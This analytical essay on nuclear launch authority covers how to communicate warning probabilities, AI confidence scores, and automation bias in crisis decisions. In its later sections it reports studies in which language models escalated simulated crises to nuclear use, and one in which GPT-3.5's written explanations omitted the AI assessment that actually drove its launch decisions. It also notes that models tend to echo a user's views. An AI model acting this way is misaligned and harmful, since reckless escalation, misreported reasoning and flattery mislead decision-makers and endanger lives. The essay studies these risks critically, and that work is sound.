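When there is no deadline, the need for speed doesn't justify sole authority. The strongest remaining argument is deterrence, because an ally or enemy might doubt an American threat of first use if other people could block it. How much they would doubt it depends on who those people are. Cabinet members chosen by the president would probably weaken the threat very little, but they are also the least independent check. A Speaker of the House from the other party would be more independent but might weaken the threat more.

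Knight-Boyle finds drawbacks in every proposal and suggests that sole authority may be the best arrangement available as long as nuclear weapons exist. But sole authority also has serious drawbacks, and her objections to the other proposals are strongest for retaliation. For first use without a deadline, requiring a meeting and two certificates would take little time and leave the president in charge. These requirements could stop a hasty president, though they would not reliably stop a determined one with compliant appointees. They would also give the duty officer firmer grounds than personal doubt for refusing an order.

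### If everyone reads the same briefing

Adding people helps only if they can notice something the president has missed. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* argues that when one person holds the launch power, the main source of that person's information and decision criteria has enormous influence. The same source could influence three people just as easily. If software combines the sensor data, estimates the casualties and drafts the briefing, the president, defense secretary and attorney general may all agree because they read the same mistaken briefing.

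Suppose, for illustration, that a briefing wrongly reports an attack, and that each official has a one-in-five chance of missing an error that is visible in the text. Three officials working independently would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Now suppose that one error in ten cannot be detected from the briefing. A single official would then miss 28 percent of all errors, and three together would miss about 11 percent. Adding more officials could not bring the figure below 10 percent. That would require information from outside the briefing.

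The 2025 Markey-Lieu bill requires two people to confirm a nuclear strike, but if the defense secretary and the chairman both look at the same merged display, the second confirmation is not an independent check. The attorney general's certificate has the same weakness, because whether a strike is proportionate depends on estimates of the deaths it would cause and prevent, and the attorney general might have to take both estimates from the software.

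An additional person can still bring independent judgment to questions that data can't answer, such as whether an interest is worth a nuclear war or whether the country can safely wait. For factual questions, a rule that adds people to the decision should give at least one participant a separate source of information and the staff to use it. In a slow crisis, the defense secretary could ask analysts for an assessment made without the software and read it before learning what the president wants to do. Congressional leaders are more politically independent of the president, but they would depend on the executive branch for nearly everything they knew about the attack. If there were only minutes to decide, the second source would probably have to be the warning center, whose crew can compare the briefing with the separate sensor reports.

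## Telling a leader how likely an attack is

Everyone who shares in the decision has to judge how far to believe the warning. If staff tell a president that the sensors are "99 percent reliable," the president could easily conclude that an attack is 99 percent likely. But the figure usually means that the sensors would detect 99 out of 100 real attacks. The president needs to know how many out of 100 warnings are real, which also depends on how often the sensors raise false alarms and how often attacks happen (the base rate).

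### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines these numbers. In words, the chance that a warning is true equals the chance of getting a true warning divided by the chance of getting any warning, true or false. In symbols, where A is an attack and W is a warning:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]

P(A) is the prior, the chance of an attack before the warning arrived. P(W | A) is the detection rate, P(W | not A) is the false-alarm rate, and P(A | W) is the chance of an attack given the warning.

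All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a satellite system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises one false alarm every ten years, or 1 in 3,650 on a given day. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. Then:

P(A | W) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.000274 × 0.99999) = 0.035

The warning is true about 3.5 percent of the time. In a million ordinary days there would be 10 attacks, and the system would detect nearly all of them. It would also raise about 274 false alarms, so only about 10 of the 284 warnings would be real.

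Now suppose the warning arrives during a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100. The same calculation then gives about a 97 percent chance that an attack is under way. The sensors and the message on the screen are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

The invented false-alarm rate is lower than NORAD's actual rate in the late 1970s. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) counted six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980, or two a year. At that rate, only about one peacetime warning in 550 would be real, and the chance that a warning during a crisis is real would fall to 65 percent.

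### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, or checking satellites against radar, can greatly improve these odds. Suppose radar confirms 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the satellites' false alarms. In a million ordinary days, radar would then confirm nearly all 10 real attacks but only about 3 of the 274 false alarms. A peacetime warning from both sensors would therefore be true about 78 percent of the time.

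That result depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. Suppose instead that the same software processes both sets of data, and a flaw makes radar confirm half of the false alarms. Radar would confirm about 137 of them, and the chance of a real attack would be about 7 percent. An officer could truthfully tell the president in both cases that satellites and radar agreed.

Sensors that work on different physical principles can still share errors. Radar software might lower its detection threshold after a satellite alarm, or an operator who expects missiles might mistake an ambiguous echo for a missile. Each sensor's error rate would not reveal this, so engineers would have to measure how often the second sensor confirms the first one's false alarms, ideally by replaying those alarms.

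A second sensor is also useful when it detects nothing. In the crisis example, the satellite warning alone makes an attack 97 percent likely. If radar that should have detected the missiles by then finds none, and its errors are independent of the satellite's, the probability drops to about 27 percent. So even a president who is 97 percent sure has a reason to wait for the radar. But until the missiles would be within radar range, the lack of a detection isn't evidence either way.

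### What changes in a crisis

A crisis can raise the false-alarm rate as well as the chance of an attack. Forces move, countries hold exercises, and an enemy may jam sensors or feed them false data. If false alarms came once a month instead of once every ten years, a single warning in the crisis example would be true only 23 percent of the time.

The rules for interpreting a signal may also loosen in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch. They distinguish launch under attack, which requires evidence from both satellites and radar, from launch on warning, which requires evidence from only one. They assume that both countries use the stricter rule in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis, but acknowledge that analysts disagree about this.

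Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account of the American procedure in their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013). NORAD, according to Blair, gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two of the three justified high confidence in an attack. If intelligence already pointed to war, a warning from either satellites or radar was enough. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained outage as a sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues found that outages happened about as often as duty officers' conferences about possible missiles, of which there were between 43 and 255 a year from 1977 to 1983.

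Blair was describing Cold War practice, and nobody outside government can confirm what the rule is now. Like Bayes' rule, the Cold War rule correctly took the crisis into account, but it gave the crisis a fixed weight. NORAD would therefore have reported "high confidence" whenever intelligence and one sensor indicated an attack. With a crisis prior of 1 in 100 and one false alarm every ten years, that combination gives a 97 percent probability of an attack, but with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and monthly false alarms, it gives about 3 percent.

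The rule could also lead a president to count the crisis twice. This would happen if staff had already taken tension with the enemy into account when they reported "high confidence," and the president then judged an attack even more likely because relations were terrible. Staff should therefore say whether their estimate already includes the crisis.

### Nobody knows the prior

*What Are the Odds* (Lundgren 2013) estimates the risk of nuclear war by three routes: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. It concludes that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years was greater than 50 percent. A 50 percent risk spread evenly over that period is about 1 in 35,000 a day. This is probably too high as a prior for a surprise missile attack, because it covers every route to nuclear war. Someone more optimistic might choose 1 in 10 million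 a day.

| Prior on an ordinary day | One sensor | Two sensors with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.5% | 78% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.04% | 3.5% |

The disagreement among the three priors hardly matters for a single peacetime warning, because all three imply that the warning is probably false, but it matters a great deal once a second sensor also indicates an attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats this as a separate problem from sensor error, because the probabilities themselves may be "fuzzy" with so little evidence.

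Staff can still measure how much a warning should change the odds of an attack. In the example, one satellite warning multiplies the odds by about 3,600, whatever they were before. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* uses it in a test for deciding whether an attack is under way. The ratio depends only on the sensors, so engineers can estimate it from test launches and records of false alarms. The prior odds are a political and military judgment, and advisers would do better to discuss them each day of a crisis than to make them up during a call that lasts a few minutes.

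### Why an AI confidence score is hard to check

AI software often attaches a score such as 0.99 to its output. A leader could rely on that score only if it were calibrated, meaning that warnings with a score of 0.99 proved true about 99 percent of the time. A single result cannot show whether scores are calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who predicts a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The prediction may have been bad, or the general may have been unlucky, and only a long series of predictions can show which is more likely.

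There have been no real missile attacks on the United States, so there are no correct warnings of one to count. Even if the warning software never made a mistake, it would need about 300 correct warnings in a row before anyone could be 95 percent sure that no more than 1 percent of its warnings were false.

Developers have to use test launches and simulated attacks instead, which can distort the score. Suppose that half the examples in the training data are attacks, so that the software has enough of them to learn from. A score of 99 percent is then based on a 50 percent chance of an attack before the signal arrived. If only 1 in 100,000 signals in service came from an attack, the same evidence would put the chance of an attack at about 0.1 percent. Engineers could correct for this if they knew what share of signals in service come from attacks, but nobody knows that.

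The next serious alarm may also be unlike anything in the training data. Classification software typically divides its confidence among the categories it has learned. If it receives data from something new, such as an unfamiliar research rocket, it may assign nearly all its confidence to the wrong category. Developers can add a check for unfamiliar signals, but they can test it only on the kinds they have thought of.

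The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that generative AI can confidently present false content, and recommends testing it under many realistic conditions with data like what it would handle in use. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that the language models of the time were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Better models may make fewer errors, but there will still be no record of real attacks to test their estimates against. If a language model writes that it is "95 percent certain," no one can know whether that figure is accurate until someone has checked many such statements against the facts.

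Developers can calibrate software's answers to narrower questions, such as whether an object is a missile, how many missiles there are or where one will land, because countries regularly launch missiles and space rockets that provide real test cases. But Agahi points out that even software that detects launches well may lack the political and military context to tell whether a launch is a threat. A sensible rule would let software give a percentage for "this is a ballistic missile" if its record supports the figure, but not for "this is an attack."

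### Officials are overconfident too

People would then have to estimate the chance of an attack, and they are also badly calibrated. Friedman collected more than 63,000 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defense colleges, from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only about 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Most of them would have scored better by answering "50 percent" for every statement.

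They were also too ready to believe that a statement was true. Friedman asked officials opposite versions of the same question. For example, some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average probabilities for the two versions added up to 110 percent instead of 100. An officer who is asked only "How likely is an attack?" may therefore give too high a figure. Asking separately for the chance of a false alarm would expose the problem if the two answers did not add up to 100 percent.

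Friedman draws a similar lesson from 2002, when American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, although the tubes were for conventional rockets. He suggests that analysts estimate the chances of several explanations at once. For a missile warning, these could include an attack, a test launch and a technical fault.

Overconfidence can be partly corrected. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about the errors of earlier groups before they began made significantly more accurate estimates, mainly because they became more cautious. However, the surveys measured quick intuition rather than the work of a warning center. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident, so good procedures may correct the bias or even overcorrect it. A missile warning leaves little time for such procedures, so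 the results on quick intuition are more relevant here than to most intelligence work.

### The official vocabulary

American intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, lists its seven levels. The table shows them beside the results of the invented example.

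| Term | Meaning | Result from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Peacetime, one sensor (3.5%) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Peacetime, two sensors with shared software (7%) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Crisis, one sensor, monthly false alarms (23%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | None |
| Likely | 55–80% | Peacetime, two sensors with independent errors (78%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None |
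| Almost certain | 95–99% | Crisis, one sensor (97%) |

The scale works poorly for very rare events. A peacetime satellite alarm raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 3.5 percent, a 3,500-fold increase, but the scale's only term for the new probability is "remote," and it has no term for the original one. A 3.5 percent chance of a nuclear attack justifies waking people up, though not launching.

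The directive separates likelihood, the chance that something is true, from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence behind that estimate is. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also explain why they are uncertain, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, consider other explanations and, where appropriate, identify what would change their minds.

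In practice, separating likelihood from confidence has not worked well. According to a 2019 paper released by the National Intelligence University (2024), the directive never defined confidence levels, and agencies used different criteria for them. Complaints from confused senior readers had led to the guidance on separate sentences. The two ideas also depend on each other. In the paper's example, it makes little sense to call an invasion "almost certain" and then express low confidence in that judgment.

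A president may also misread the warning teams' phrase "high confidence". In Blair's account, the teams use it to report whether an attack is under way, so it expresses likelihood. But a president who reads intelligence reports every morning would have learned that it describes the quality of the evidence. Either the warning teams or the intelligence agencies should change their terms.

### Words, percentages, ranges and counts

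People often read probability words differently from what the writer meant, even when an official list defines them. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* and found that participants' interpretations matched the official meanings better when they saw a percentage, with or without a word, than when they saw only a word. They also reanalyzed another team's data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) and supported that team's conclusion that intelligence agencies' current methods do not give writers and readers a shared understanding.

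In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built lists that define probability words according to how people interpret them. Readers understood these lists better than those of the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

Probability words can also imply a recommendation. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that these words convey the recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. This is a strong argument for using numbers in a nuclear warning, because the assessment should not push the president towards a response before anyone has presented the options.

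Intelligence agencies have often resisted percentages because a number might seem more scientific than the judgment behind it. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave 407 national security officials, in two groups, fictional decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Some officials read the probabilities as words and others as percentages. In the group of 199, average support for the rescue on a seven-point scale was 5.3 among officials who saw words and 4.5 among those who saw percentages, while support for waiting for more information was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with percentages. In the group of 208, overall support hardly differed between the two formats. Neither result suggests that percentages make officials rush.

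People may be more overconfident when they estimate probabilities in numbers than in words. Friedman and colleagues found this in a second experiment, especially among people who were poor at the task, but the format made no meaningful difference in Friedman's larger study. Staff should still base a percentage on records and prepared calculations where they can, rather than on a number that comes to mind during the call.

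A range such as 60 to 90 percent describes an uncertain prior more honestly than a single figure, but it may be harder to use. Mandel, Tran and colleagues found in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* that people calculated more accurately with single figures than with words, but ranges such as ".70 to .80" were no better than words. A briefer could state one best estimate and give the range if asked.

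Unlike a percentage, a count such as "about 10 of 284 warnings" makes the base rate visible. These experiments compared words, percentages and ranges but not counts, so they cannot show whether counts would help a leader under pressure. Counts seem best suited to training, where there is time to explain what the 284 refers to.

### Rewriting a warning

Suppose that satellites have detected missiles during a crisis and that radar is not yet able to see them. A poor warning would be:

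> "Our warning system, which is 99 percent reliable, has high confidence that we are under attack."

A better one, with invented figures, would be:

> "Satellite data indicate 20 missiles heading toward us. Taking the current crisis into account, we think an attack is likely, about 75 percent, with about a 25 percent chance of a false alarm or test. We can check with radar in four minutes."

The new sentence starts with the evidence and names the sensor, so the president can distinguish what the satellites detected from what the staff concluded. It leaves out "99 percent reliable," which describes the equipment and can lead to the mistake discussed at the start of this section. It also drops "high confidence," because the president could take it to mean either strong evidence or a high chance of attack.

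The statement includes "allowing for the current crisis" so that the president doesn't count the crisis twice. It gives the estimate as a word with a percentage because people understand that better than a word alone. "We think" shows that the staff are responsible for the judgment. Mentioning a false alarm or a test counters the tendency to consider only the explanation in the question. It also helps the president remember that one chance in four is a lot when the response is a nuclear strike.

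The last part covers what could change the estimate, and when. If radar is as good as in the earlier example and its errors are independent, the estimate would rise from 75 percent to more than 99 percent if radar confirmed the attack, and fall to about 3 percent if radar found nothing. The president can then decide whether the radar result is worth a four-minute wait.

The better version takes about 15 seconds to read aloud, a quarter of the one-minute briefing in Blair's timeline. If radar could not report before the deadline, as might happen in an attack from a nearby submarine, its last part should read "radar cannot check before the deadline to launch." The president would then know that launching before the deadline meant accepting a one-in-four chance that there was no attack.

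## How people use machine advice in a crisis

A carefully worded warning helps only if people give it roughly the weight it deserves. Some people trust machine advice too much and others too little. Researchers have measured this in civilians, cadets and soldiers, but never in a head of state, and mostly on tasks far less serious than a nuclear launch.

### Too much trust and too little

People who show automation bias tend to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without checking adequately. Those who show algorithm aversion tend to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

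Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice from a machine. For example, a warning crew might pass on a false alarm because the software reported an attack. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a crew overlooks a failed sensor that the software did not flag.

People usually worry about automation bias when they discuss nuclear weapons, but either tendency could lead to a launch on a false alarm:

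| | Person follows the software | Person rejects the software |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly reports an attack | Automation bias, and a possible mistaken launch | Correct rejection, as in Petrov's case |
| Software correctly calls a warning false | Correct use | Algorithm aversion, and a possible mistaken launch |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a real example of people rejecting correct machine advice. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

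Accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Attack-warning software would be especially likely to have this effect, because it would correctly report "no attack" on thousands of ordinary days and staff would have learned to trust it long before a crisis.

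### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on how people use machine advice in a military setting. It tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested.

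In a 2022 survey, participants with the least AI experience were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias leveled off among the most experienced. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's stated competence also affected their responses. The survey shows that people can rely on an algorithm too little or too much on the same task. But its participants were ordinary adults looking at pictures, so it cannot show how often a president would make either error.

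In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for the civilians. (The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14 and 23 percent, but a similar ratio.) Cadets switched almost equally often for AI and human advisers, but nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested (8.5 percent) as when it was not (4.6 percent). The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias and that their trust in the software was better calibrated.

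The cadets were also much better at recognizing aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time, while the civilians were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so part of the difference may reflect skill at the task rather than better judgment about AI. The experimenters also chose at random whether each suggestion was right, so the "extensively tested" label was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. Trusting a tested system more would be sensible in real life, but the result also means that a few words of description can increase trust without any improvement in the advice.

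The cadets were volunteers, about 22 years old on average, who received a little course credit for taking part. They may be similar to the officers who will staff warning centers in ten years, but they are a poor guide to how a president would act, because a president may have no training in the task and cannot check the answer against a picture.

### Soldiers who distrusted the software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found mainly the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in an experiment with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Participants used a realistic copy of an AI system for selecting targets. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of this aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. When the recommendations came with explanations, participants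 were less averse to them and evaluated them more thoughtfully.

This seems to conflict with the account of the Lavender user who spent about twenty seconds on each target. People may be more careful in an experiment than in a war with thousands of targets waiting. The account may also be misleading. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. If so, the important human judgment was setting that threshold.

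In the Israeli study, people became more skeptical as the possible harm grew, which offers some hope for nuclear decisions. But the participants were judging whether to attack, and they could avoid causing harm by rejecting the recommendation. A president who hears that missiles are on the way may expect terrible harm from either choice. Reducing aversion to machine advice also helps only when the advice is right, because an explanation that makes a wrong recommendation more persuasive adds to automation bias.

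People may also ignore the machine altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes Australian simulations of decisions about lethal force, whose findings suggest that participants may sometimes disregard an AI tool's data entirely. A strength of this research is that it observed what people did, while other studies rely on stated attitudes. For the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly a hundred American officers rated their trust in AI-enhanced military technologies whose descriptions were randomized, but an officer who claims to distrust such technology might still follow it when time is short.

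### In Petrov's position

The experiment that most closely resembles a nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis. It put 113 people in a position somewhat like Petrov's, where an AI system indicated an attack but other evidence suggested otherwise.

Participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one they saw 25 warning indicators and had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. One group had only the indicators. The other two also received a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI system trained on military data, but the experimenter had written the figures. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One AI group received good assessments every time, while the other once received an absurdly high risk estimate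 for a quiet situation.

In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI system estimated a 67 percent chance of attack and recommended a preemptive nuclear strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had always performed well | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

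The numbers of people in the table come from multiplying the percentages by the total. The experiment was small, and by these counts its main finding depends on about eight extra launches. More than two-thirds of the participants had no significant relevant expertise, and all of them knew that nobody would die.

No group received the same assessment from a human expert, so the experiment cannot show that people trusted the machine because it was a machine. They might have followed a general with four correct predictions just as readily. The civilians in the aircraft experiment also switched nearly as often for a human analyst (11.1 percent) as for an AI (12.1 percent). The distinction matters less for nuclear warnings than for psychology, because a mistaken launch is equally bad whatever led people to defer.

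Trusting the system after four good results was not foolish in itself. It is more worrying that these participants launched on a 67 percent chance of attack, which left a one-in-three chance that no attack was coming. Across all the crises, participants became more likely than not to launch once their own estimate passed about 61 percent. They were considering a strike before any North Korean launch, so this threshold does not carry over to a president who believes missiles are already in flight. But it does suggest that clearly stating an honest percentage would not by itself stop someone from treating a probable attack as a certain one.

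The group that had seen the AI fail behaved much like the group that had no AI. This is encouraging for training, but participants had seen the failure only minutes earlier, and nobody knows whether the effect would last for months. People may also lose trust in the wrong system. In Parakh and Feigh (2026), *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, 26 video-game players commanded a simulated naval battle with one AI adviser for attack and another for defense. After a poor result, they often misjudged which decisions had caused it and blamed the wrong adviser.

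### Accepting the advice one already agrees with

The same leader could show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, accepting the machine's advice when it fits an existing belief and dismissing it when it does not. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports that participants described this pattern at a workshop of the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders.

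The participants included former military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers from Europe, North America and Australia. In groups, they worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. In the first round, they had ordinary intelligence updates and diplomatic options. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruptions. In the third, software also warned them where bias might affect their decisions but made no recommendations. An AI decision-support tool supplied predictions and threat warnings during the exercise.

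When the tool's output matched a group's expectations, members tended to treat it as confirmation. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant recalled. When the output contradicted the group, members were more likely to set it aside than to investigate. Few groups identified when users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in it. Participants also thought that people who were unsure of themselves might rely on the system for everything.

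The workshop was a small exercise in reflection rather than a trial. The report gives no headcount and no measurements of trust. Much of what participants described was how they thought real leaders would behave. Every group did the rounds in the same order, so any change in the third round might have come from practice. The pattern is still plausible, because psychologists have long known that people seek support for what they already believe.

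An invented example shows why it is harmful for leaders to trust software only when it agrees with them. Suppose a leader's first impression of ambiguous warnings is right 70 percent of the time and software is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. They would agree in 62 percent of cases and be right in about 90 percent of those, so the leader would have good reason to feel more confident when they agreed. When they disagreed, the software would be right 63 percent of the time. A leader who overruled it in every disagreement would gain confidence from the agreements but still be right 70 percent of the time overall, the same as without the software.

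If the software had learned from reports written by the same staff who briefed the leader, its agreement with them would not justify added confidence. Language models also tend to give answers that match a user's apparent views. If a president's question reveals a suspicion that an adversary is bluffing, the model may agree because of how the question was asked.

The aircraft experiments could not have detected this problem, because Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias and algorithm aversion only in rounds where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Neither count would have included a participant who was wrong and became certain when the AI agreed. For a leader deciding whether to wait for radar, that false certainty could be the most dangerous effect. One workshop participant suggested that a confident prediction that war is unlikely might also do harm, by tempting a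 leader to take bigger risks.

### When the leader never sees the software

In all these experiments, the decision-maker knew about the adviser and received its advice directly. A president would more likely hear a conclusion from an officer who got it from an analyst who had used the software. Something similar already happens in conventional war. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that, in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets. The system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

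Pogrebna and Paul divide a nuclear crisis into detection, interpretation, deliberation and decision, and point out that each stage inherits the errors of the one before. Information about uncertainty can also be lost between stages, even when each person does the job properly. Suppose software estimates a 67 percent chance of an attack. An analyst writes "likely," the correct word on the intelligence agencies' scale. The warning team, which has only three levels of confidence to choose from, reports medium confidence. The officer on the conference call says that the team has medium confidence in an attack, and the president never learns that the judgment began as a software estimate.

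The president in this example is trusting an officer, so he or she shows no automation bias in the usual sense. Any bias was the analyst's. A test that measured only how leaders respond to AI would therefore not detect it, and a rule that kept AI out of the briefing room but let analysts use it freely would not prevent it.

Staff can also make an error harder to question. Workshop participants said that groups often followed whoever spoke with confidence, and that objecting felt difficult once the group had tentatively agreed. Some had seen advisers tell senior officials what the officials seemed to want to hear. If an analyst knows that the president expects an attack, the analyst may pass on the software's alarming results and leave out the reassuring ones, so selective trust would shape the advice before the president had made any choice.

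Software might also pass errors to other software. The Petrov experiment tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the same crises, ten times under each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. After good advice in the earlier crises, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its written explanation did not mention the AI assessment and instead described the warning indicators as high-risk. An officer who read only those explanations would have thought that the sensor evidence supported a strike. Both models are long out of date, and the runs were few.

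Labeling AI-generated material, as Shanahan proposes, would at least let people trace an assessment to its source. But a label alone may not do much, since the cadets responded about equally to advice from an AI and from a human. A leader would also need to know what evidence the analyst had checked independently. In a simulated Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. That may be wise in a slow crisis, but a president with six minutes to decide would have little time for it.

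### What a language model might recommend

The harm from trusting machine advice too much would also depend on what the advice is. Several studies have asked language models to handle simulated international crises, and the models have often escalated them.

A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the study's own, more cautious wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive." The study is one of the few direct comparisons with human experts, but it tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

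In another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, eight simulated countries responded to one another over a 14-day crisis. A language model controlled each country, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes all five models tested as prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear use. They escalated even when the simulation began without an invasion or cyberattack.

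Payne, a professor at King's College London, used newer models and much longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. All three companies have since released newer models. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The crises included tests of an alliance, competition for resources, fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival.

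On each turn, both models first assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident or an unauthorized act, and disclosed this only to that model.

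The table shows how far each model went in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2, both through simulated accidents |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. That figure seems to count every action ranked at or above tactical nuclear use on his scale, including threats of a strategic strike, in which no weapon is fired. Claude, explaining one such threat, described it as "staying below actual nuclear use." The true rate may therefore be lower than 95 percent, though it was clearly high.

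Opponents backed down only a quarter of the time after a nuclear action of any kind, including a threat. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly. The mildest step any of them took was to return to the starting position.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most from game to game. In games without a deadline, it usually showed restraint, reached the tactical level in only one of six appearances, and lost to both rivals. In games with a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. Twice it chose an extreme action just short of all-out war, and a simulated accident escalated the conflict to all-out war. In one case, it had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets."

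### How much depends on the prompts

The instructions encouraged aggression, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these games predict real advice. Payne told the models that they were playing national leaders, one of whom was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again," and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. A model could win by gaining ground or knocking out its opponent, and in some scenarios a side that was losing at the deadline had lost for good. Under those rules, a last-minute nuclear strike can be a sensible move in a game. An adviser told to protect civilians and find a way out of the crisis might recommend very different actions.

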